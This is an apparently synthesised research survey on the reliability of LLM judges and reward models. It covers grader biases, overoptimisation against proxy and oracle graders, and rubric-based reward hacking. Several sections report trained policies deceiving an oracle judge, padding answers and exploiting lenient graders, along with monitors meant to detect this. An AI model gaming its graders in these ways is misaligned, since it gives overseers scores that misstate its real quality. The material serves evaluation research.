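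Trained reward models can have the opposite bias, favoring concise answers over wordy ones. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the reward model Skywork-Qwen-8B scored a correct solution above a wrong one 84.9% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 71.0% of the time when it was wordy. An older model, DeBERTa, favored wordy solutions, with 49.5% when the correct one was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy. Developers therefore need to measure the direction of the bias before they correct for it, because a length penalty would have made Skywork-Qwen-8B's bias worse.

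### Wording and layout

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness is free software that generates tests of this kind for any LLM judge. It can paraphrase an answer, lengthen or shorten it, or change its blank lines, spacing or indentation. It can also rewrite an answer so that the correct verdict reverses. People can check the altered answers before the judge scores them.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tried it on four judges and concluded that layout changes do more damage than paraphrasing. The evidence for this is mixed. The figures below are the average shares of verdicts that matched the expected one:

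| Test | School essays | HarmBench (harmful requests) | FORTRESS (security risks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer repeated | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout changed (three versions) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrased | 60% | 72% | 58% |

On FORTRESS, paraphrasing hurt the judges' performance more than changing the layout did. On the essays, scored from 1 to 6, the judges did no better with unchanged text than with altered layouts, so their poor performance there probably reflects general instability. HarmBench gives the best support for the conclusion, but most tests used only about ten items. With ten items, a success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. With 100 items, the range narrows to 71–87%.

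### Whether judges favour their own models

A judge may rank its own answers highly because they are good, so Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answers with the average rank the other seven judges gave the same answers. Even with the models' names hidden, all eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the names reduced the effect by only 0.09 places, so hiding them is not an effective safeguard.

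Simpler measures of self-preference can mislead. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rival answers, but the other judges also ranked them best. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above rival answers in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet it still ranked them higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, probably because it scores strictly, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't establish which judges were right.

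Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are objective. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program could check. For criteria that answers had failed, it compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although it made few errors overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratios were mostly between 1.0 and 1.5, and few were statistically significant. On HealthBench, after adjusting for its usual leniency, GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4.6 points out of 100, enough to change the order of closely matched models.

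Some apparent self-preference arises because judges have difficulty grading questions they can't answer themselves. To measure this effect, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured how often the judge preferred the replacement. On open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own worse answer 39.1% of the time, but only 6.8 percentage points remained after subtracting the rate for the other model's answers. Gemma 2 9B preferred its own worse answer 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 points remained after the same subtraction. Across their experiments, this difficulty explained about 90% of the measured self-preference on average.

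Most of those judges are old and small, and Pombal and colleagues still found a large effect for GPT-5 when they compared answers of similar difficulty. Even without favouritism, a judge can give its own model an unfair advantage, because the model's errors fall on the questions that are hard for the judge, while a rival's errors may fall on questions that the judge can grade well. It is safer to use a judge from a model family that is not being compared.

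### Seven tests for a grader

These tests cover the faults above. Running the relevance, factuality and completeness graders on every altered answer also shows whether the three axes are separate, because only the intended score should change.

| Test | Fault it can reveal | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the grader again | Random error | Same | Same | Same |
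| Swap two answers | Position bias | Same winner | Same winner | Same winner |
| Add true but irrelevant text | Length bias | Falls | Same | Same |
| Paraphrase or change the layout | Style bias | Same | Same | Same |
| Delete a required point | Missed omissions | Same | Same | Falls |
| Insert one false, on-topic statement | Missed errors | Same | Falls | Same |
| Compare the judge's own model family with others | Self-preference | Same gap as outside graders | Same gap as outside graders | Same gap as outside graders |

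For example, suppose a developer tests a completeness judge on 100 answers, each to a question with five required points. The judge scores from 0 to 5, so deleting one point should cost about 1 point. These numbers are invented:

| Version | Average score | Average change | Standard deviation of changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.60 | | |
| Original, run again | 3.62 | +0.02 | 0.5 |
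| Two irrelevant sentences added | 3.90 | +0.30 | 0.8 |
| One required point deleted | 3.00 | −0.60 | 0.9 |

The margin of error for the padding effect is 1.96 × 0.8/√100, or about 0.16, so the true effect is probably between 0.14 and 0.46. The rerun shows that chance doesn't explain the effect. The judge also deducts too little for a missing point, and adding two sentences of filler recovers half of it. Running every version ten times would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't remove the judge's bias toward filler.

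A judge's self-preference is the gap between its average scores for its own model family and for other models, minus the same gap in outside graders' scores. Suppose the judge gives its own family an average of 4.4 and other models 3.9, while outside graders give them 4.1 and 4.0. The gaps are 0.5 and 0.1, so the judge's self-preference is 0.4 points. Subtracting one gap from the other removes the effects of both the judge's general strictness and any real difference in quality.

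A more demanding test is to make an answer worse in steps. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) adds increasing amounts of factual error and checks that factuality scores fall with each increase. *C2-Faith* (2026) does the same for completeness by deleting from 10% to 70% of the middle steps in correct reasoning. Some changes can be made by a program without a language model. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses the same code in every language to alter numbers, cut final sentences and repeat text. But the last sentence of an answer may be unnecessary, in which case cutting it shouldn't lower the completeness score. A person should therefore choose which required point to delete, and check that each inserted statement is false and each paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

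## Training a model against a grader while an oracle scores the result

Tests on altered answers reveal only the faults someone thought to test for. Training a policy against the grader is a harder test, because the policy tries thousands of variations and learns to repeat whatever scores well. During training, researchers have a second grader, the oracle, score the same policy. If the first grader's scores keep rising while the oracle's fall, the policy has over-optimised against the first grader.

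### How the experiment works

Most of these experiments follow the design of Gao and colleagues:

1. Choose a strong grader as the oracle. Theirs was a reward model with 6 billion parameters.
2. Collect pairs of answers from the policy and let the oracle pick the better one in each pair. They made 100,000 of these labels.
3. Train a weaker grader, the proxy, on the labels. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
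4. Optimise against the proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling.
5. Score the resulting answers with the oracle.

Researchers use an oracle instead of human raters because fitting a curve takes measurements at many points in training, and detecting small effects takes many labels at each point. An oracle can label any number of answers, and it gives the same answer the same score every time. Researchers treat its score as the true one, so they can measure how far the grader's score differs from it.

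People are less consistent than an oracle, so some researchers add noise to the oracle's choices. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had their oracle choose between answers at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model. When the oracle labeled the same pair twice, the labels matched only about 62% of the time.

### What an oracle cannot show

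Dwaracherla and colleagues built their oracle from Google's Gemini Pro and trained it on human preferences. On new pairs, it matched the human choice 75.5% of the time for helpfulness and 74.8% for harmlessness. Both figures were better than the best earlier results on the same data, but the oracle still disagreed with the human choice on about one pair in four, and the experiment treated the oracle's choice as correct. The same oracle labelled the data and computed the final win rates, so a higher win rate shows only that the system had learned the oracle's preferences.

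The design therefore measures the gap between the proxy and the oracle, but not between the oracle and human judgments. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. If the oracle rewards something that people don't value, every curve in the experiment can still look good.

Evaluations without an oracle have the same problem. *ODIN* (2024) notes that a policy can exploit a bias that its reward model shares with the LLM judge evaluating it. The paper plots scores against answer length, so that a policy gets no credit for scores raised only by longer answers.

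### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe how the oracle's score changes during optimisation. Both use d, the square root of the KL distance between the optimised policy and the starting model:

best-of-n sampling: oracle score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: oracle score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting model scores 0. The constant a sets the early gain, b sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain, and both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n.

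With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives these scores:

| d | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle score | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 |

The slope is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. These numbers are only an illustration, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question. The real experiments stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

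For reinforcement learning, the score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is about 1.4, at d = 2.7. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling does for the same gain, so d is a poor scale for comparing the two methods.

The researchers chose the formulas by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, but it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

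Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy then have true scores that average 1 point above the overall mean. Choosing a higher-scoring answer still helps, but half as much as it appears to. For the true score to fall, the proxy has to go wrong on unusual answers in particular. For example, it might learn from answers of moderate length that longer is better, and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error is mostly responsible for b.

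Larger proxies had a smaller b, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't raise the oracle's score at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of the oracle and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO.

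Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. With M comparisons and a KL distance of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

This growth is slow, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the limit by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The formula also suggests stopping before the KL distance goes much beyond log M (11.5 for 100,000 comparisons), because the risk then outweighs the benefit.

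Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter oracle, raising M from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak oracle score, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is hard to confirm. They added comparisons by adding questions, so part of the gain may come from more varied questions. They picked or reweighted stored answers instead of training a policy, so the advice on when to stop remains untested in real training.

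### When the oracle is fooled too

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once policies could manipulate a grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally what that can look like. Its oracle was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first, having been trained on the oracle's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. The researchers then used each judge to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

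Most policies trained with the non-reasoning judges ended with the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the oracle's score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline, and neither did a KL penalty.

With the reasoning judges, the oracle's score kept rising. It climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. One of these policies, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, also did remarkably well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. So did a second Llama policy, whose reasoning judge compared pairs of answers. These are their win rates next to those of two much stronger models:

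| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

After a small model from 2024 apparently matched o3, Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that both policies had learned to produce outputs that deceived the oracle and GPT-4.1. They rewrote the oracle's prompt several times, but it still failed to catch the deception.

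The experiment could detect the non-reasoning judges' failure because the oracle's score fell. The reasoning judges led to a worse failure, which looked like success on every automatic measure and was found only by reading the answers. A second grader, GPT-4.1, also missed it, but GPT-4.1 was a weak check because it comes from the same company as the oracle.

A likely reason is that the reasoning judges had learned to reason like the oracle, so answers that fooled them were likely to fool it too. Consistent with this, when the researchers trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the oracle's reasoning, the oracle's score for the policies fell, as it did with the non-reasoning judges.

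### When reasoning judges do worse

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the opposite result for reasoning. The oracle was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on pairs of Reddit stories to prefer the one with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled pairs for smaller Qwen3 judges, which either reasoned first or gave only a verdict.

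At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the oracle more often on the test set than the verdict-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the oracle rated policies trained with the verdict-only judges higher. Their average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60.

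Judge size also mattered. The best judge for a policy with 4 billion parameters was the verdict-only judge with 14 billion, so it can help to use a judge much larger than the policy it trains.

Two findings give good reason to doubt that the higher-rated policies wrote better stories. A larger Qwen3 model that compared the two kinds of policy chose the verdict-only side in just 42 of 80 cases. And in one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated version of the verdict-only policy opened with the same line. A reader would quickly tire of that repetition, but an oracle that compares two stories at a time cannot detect it.

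One possible explanation for the studies' different results is that Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed for Liu and colleagues. Another is that the oracle's scores may partly reward a judge for resembling the oracle. Liu and colleagues' oracle reasons, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did better. Raychev and colleagues' oracle gives only a verdict, as did their best judges. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but it is a reason to distrust general claims that one kind of judge is better for training.

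### Experiments with an exact oracle

On some tasks a program can compute the truth, so the oracle makes no errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses rules that allow or block requests to a computer system. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and the model has to explain which features led to the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered), which is similar to relevance, with recall (the share of a sufficient explanation that the model cited), which is similar to completeness.

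The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against graders with known faults. Its true score before this training was 0.73. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Fault in the training grader | Selection error | Final true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
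| Measures recall only | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Selection error is the chance that the grader prefers the worse of two test explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The researchers measured it on prepared explanations before any training.

When graders did not check for unnecessary features, the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one run, the score from the grader that checked only for sufficiency ended at 0.94, while the true score had fallen to 0.67. One explanation from late in training cited eight features where three were enough. Wu and colleagues' policy padded in much the same way when it was trained without a relevance model.

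The grader that checked only the decision had the worst selection error but did less damage. It gave nearly every explanation full marks. The training algorithm learns only from score differences between answers to the same question, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. A model keeps learning from a grader that is partly right, so such a grader can do more harm than one that is no better than chance.

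Random misreading weakened the training signal without pushing the model towards any particular bad habit. Confusing related features did little harm, because it rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher. The one LLM judge in the study, a Claude Haiku model, did no measurable harm. The model trained against it finished at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact grader. That was a single run on a narrow task, so it is only weak evidence that LLM judges would do no harm elsewhere.

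For the same selection error, graders that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as graders that scored too low. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that a generous grader rewards a bad habit the model can learn, while a harsh one mostly wastes good examples. When they repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, the same patterns appeared, but the damage from the sufficiency grader shrank from about 0.22 to between 0.02 and 0.10. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. The study is therefore better evidence about which grader faults are dangerous than about how much damage to expect.

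School mathematics also has an answer key. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on word problems, with LLM judges that never saw the correct answer. These are results for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters, before training and after 150 steps:

| Judge | AUC at the start | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct | Share of wrong answers newly accepted |
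| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |

AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last column gives the share of wrong answers of the kind the judge would have rejected at the start that it accepted late in training. With the weakest judge, the policy ended up with perfect marks but almost no correct answers.

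None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. The judges clearly limited the gains of the larger policy, which has 1.5 billion parameters, because training it with the answer key instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller policy gained little even from the answer key, so the judges can't be the only reason for its lack of progress.

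Wang also asked whether a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy. The 0.5B policy fooled a 3B judge about 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy fooled a 7B judge, even though the 3B judge had the larger lead. This suggests that replacing a weak judge is safer than relying on the policy being even weaker. But 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the effects of ability and lead, and the study has no clean test of a judge weaker than its policy.

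### Does test accuracy predict usefulness in training?

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers, which works reasonably well when judges vary widely in ability. In Wang's experiment, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. But the relationship is loose. In the table above, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B started with almost the same AUC, and the policy fooled one much more than the other.

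Among good judges, test accuracy can rank them in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the oracle (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and then trained policies with it:

| Judge | Agreement with the oracle | Oracle's score for the policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the oracle's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, learned from the oracle's reasoning | 89.3 | Ended high |
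| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, learned from the oracle's reasoning | 85.9 | Ended high |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to over-optimisation, while training against the one with the lowest did not, at least by the oracle's scores. However, one of the high scores came from a policy that was deceiving the oracle. Raychev and colleagues saw a similar reversal within a single training run. A judge saved at step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the same judge at step 300, with 82.3%. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that moderately accurate reward models trained the best policies.

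One reason is that a test set contains answers written before training, while the judge has to grade answers written during it. Suppose judge A is wrong on a random 10% of pairs, and judge B is wrong only when the worse answer is padded. If 2% of the test pairs have a padded worse answer, B's accuracy is 98% and A's is 90%. But training against B teaches the model to pad its answers, so B gets more and more pairs wrong. A's errors don't favour any particular kind of answer, so the model can't learn to exploit them.

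A more useful test set would contain many of the bad answers that training might produce, even if they are rare at the start. Arunkumar and colleagues' test explanations included padded, incomplete and irrelevant ones, which is probably why selection error was informative. Selection error still has limits, since the grader with the highest error wasn't the most harmful. A developer choosing between two good judges should therefore run a short training trial with each, have people read some of the resulting answers, and score the rest with graders that weren't used in training.

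## Scoring a trained model again with graders it never trained on

A developer who trains a model for real users has no oracle reward model. The next best option is to save copies of the policy during training and score them with held-out graders, which are not used in training. As with an oracle, if the training score keeps rising after the held-out scores stop rising, this suggests that the policy is exploiting the training grader's mistakes.

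*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out graders to separate two faults. The training grader may misapply the rubric, or the rubric itself may leave out something important. A held-out grader that uses the same rubric can reveal only the first fault.

### Counting the credit that a panel rejects

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the Qwen model's answers to 300 test questions.

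Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only newly credited criteria, which the training grader marks as met now but did not at the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Here is an invented example for the question about an oil fire:

| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, step 100 | Training grader, step 125 | Panel judges who accept it at step 125 |
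| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says to cover the pan with a lid | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Warns against using water | 4 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Says to turn off the heat | 3 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Says to leave the lid on until the pan is cool | 2 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 11. Of these, all three judges reject only the one about leaving the lid on, which has a weight of 2, so the rate is 2/11, or 18%. The heat criterion doesn't count because the policy already had credit for it at step 100. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion keeps the estimate low. With a majority vote, the water criterion would also count, and the rate would be 6/11, or 55%.

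The two training graders gave very different results:

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, nearly two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no panel judge considered met. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

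The rate can rise because real improvement has slowed, even if the policy isn't exploiting more errors. For example, if a policy gains 60 points of deserved credit and 40 of undeserved credit between two checks, and later gains 20 and 40, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. The held-out scores are therefore worth watching too. The percentages below are the panel's scores for the two policies trained with GPT-4o-mini, and the HealthBench scores of both medical policies, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

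| Step | Panel, medicine | Panel, science | HealthBench, trained with GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24.6 | 30.2 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 150 | 35.8 | 33.9 | 27.5 | 28.5 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 35.3 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 35.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (19% by the paper's figures, though its text says a quarter). These declines are small, and the researchers trained each policy only once. But the declines didn't show in GPT-4o-mini's own scores, which were at or near their highest when training ended.

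The panel can be wrong too. Its members scored 79 to 81 in macro-F1 against about 3,200 expert verdicts per field, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so some of the credit that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may reflect ordinary disagreement between graders. GPT-4o-mini scored only about five points lower (76 in medicine and 75 in science), yet training against it went much worse. The experts had labelled answers from GPT-4 models, so this comparison can't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy that has learned to get high scores from a grader.

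In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a steeper decline. They trained Qwen3 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescore it every 20 steps on questions from other datasets. On hard HealthBench questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell more than 21 points from its peak.

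They look at whether the judges' scores move apart during training and ignore the size of the gap. If Claude were always 30 points stricter than GPT-4o-mini, the gap would be large from the first step, but that constant difference couldn't make one score fall while the other rises. The pattern could still appear if the held-out judge's errors change along with the policy, so someone also has to read the answers. Here, the late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

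### Three ways to misread a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the training grader had made. The examples here are invented:

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Says to cover the pan and turn off the heat | "Cover the pan." |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains why water is dangerous | "Never use water." |
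| Accepting a related or vaguer statement | 29.4% | Says to leave the lid on until the pan is cool | "Take care with hot pans." |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both models and hardly changed during training. In most of the first group, and in a third of all cases, the criterion had two conditions and the answer met only one. Splitting such criteria in two would be an easy fix, although the study doesn't test it.

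### When the rubric rewards a worse answer

To look for gaps in the rubrics, the researchers had the panel compare the original model with the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B. The panel judged answers to 500 questions, once with the rubrics and once without them. On 432 questions, both comparisons produced a winner. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 373 of these (86%). Without them, it preferred the original model on 355 (82%). (The paper's headline figures are 85.8% and 78.4%, probably because they treat ties differently.)

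In the comparison without rubrics, the judges also scored each quality from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated this on HealthBench questions:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
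| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The rubrics' weighting is a likely reason. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length rose from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

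However, the prompt for the judges without rubrics favored concise answers. It included conciseness as one of the five qualities, along with instructions to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Someone who wants thorough answers might disagree with these judges' overall verdict.

The fall in factual correctness also needs careful interpretation, because the scale counts errors regardless of the answer's length. One or two errors earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. In a separate analysis of claims, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to have more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a larger share of wrong claims (−0.01). A grader that measured the share of claims that were correct might therefore have found little change. The evidence that answers became padded is stronger than the evidence that their individual claims became less reliable.

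The changes on HealthBench may be smaller simply because answers to its questions became only two thirds longer, while answers to the other questions nearly tripled in length. Mahmoud and colleagues instead link the smaller changes to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, in which inclusion criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. But the policy wasn't trained on those rubrics, and these judges weren't given them.

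A better training grader reduced the drop in the overall score but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, the score fell 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell 1.65 and 0.31 points. The medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B nevertheless gained 10 points on HealthBench. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it revealed the effect of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes but not the drop that remained with the better grader.

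Some gains remain when judges score the answers without a rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a system that retrieves documents and writes answers from them. Two judges from different model families rescored the answers using a reference answer but no rubric, and their ranking of the training methods matched the ranking from the retrieval tests. One judge was Mistral 7B, a small model, so the check was not especially demanding.

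### A warning sign that needs no panel

Running three large models every 25 steps is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each check, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. A program then calculates how probable those answers are under the same policy, with and without the rubric:

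gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

Suppose the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, a gap of −0.3. If the first average later rises to −0.7 and the second stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.1, and the policy now writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. Writing that way is a good target by the rubric's standard, because even the untrained model scored 75% with the panel in medicine when the rubric was in its prompt. That is about twice the best score in the medical column above.

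Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two measures that improve during training will be correlated, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at GPT-4o-mini's highest score.

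The gap can't show what a rubric leaves out, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until the end, although the judges without rubrics preferred the original model.

### Planting a bias to see when exploitation starts

In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed with a known bias by adding 0.5 to an LLM judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, which could be certain words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise or a particular layout. They used the judge's score without the bonus to measure quality. They dated the start of exploitation to the step when the average bonus had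 grown noticeably and the feature had become common in the top-scoring answers.

Each bias was tested on two sets of tasks with Qwen3 4B. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 (warm closings on health questions) and step 478 (self-praise when following instructions). Exploitation generally started earlier when the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise was rarer in good answers than in bad ones, so ordinary training initially discouraged it.

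Training with a bonus for self-praise could do large damage. On health questions, it lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. A general benchmark could fail to show the damage. Of two policies trained to follow instructions, the one rewarded for self-praise scored higher than the one trained without a bonus on Arena-Hard, which also relies on an LLM judge (10.5 against 8.5), but lower on a test of following instructions (23.7 against 33.3).

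Wang and colleagues also gave an AI agent the training logs, without the bonus or the quality score, and asked it to find when exploitation began. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined samples from one step at a time, missed three of the six cases. The agent could compare early answers with late ones, which makes growing exploitation easier to spot. All six runs contained exploitation, so this test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

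### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

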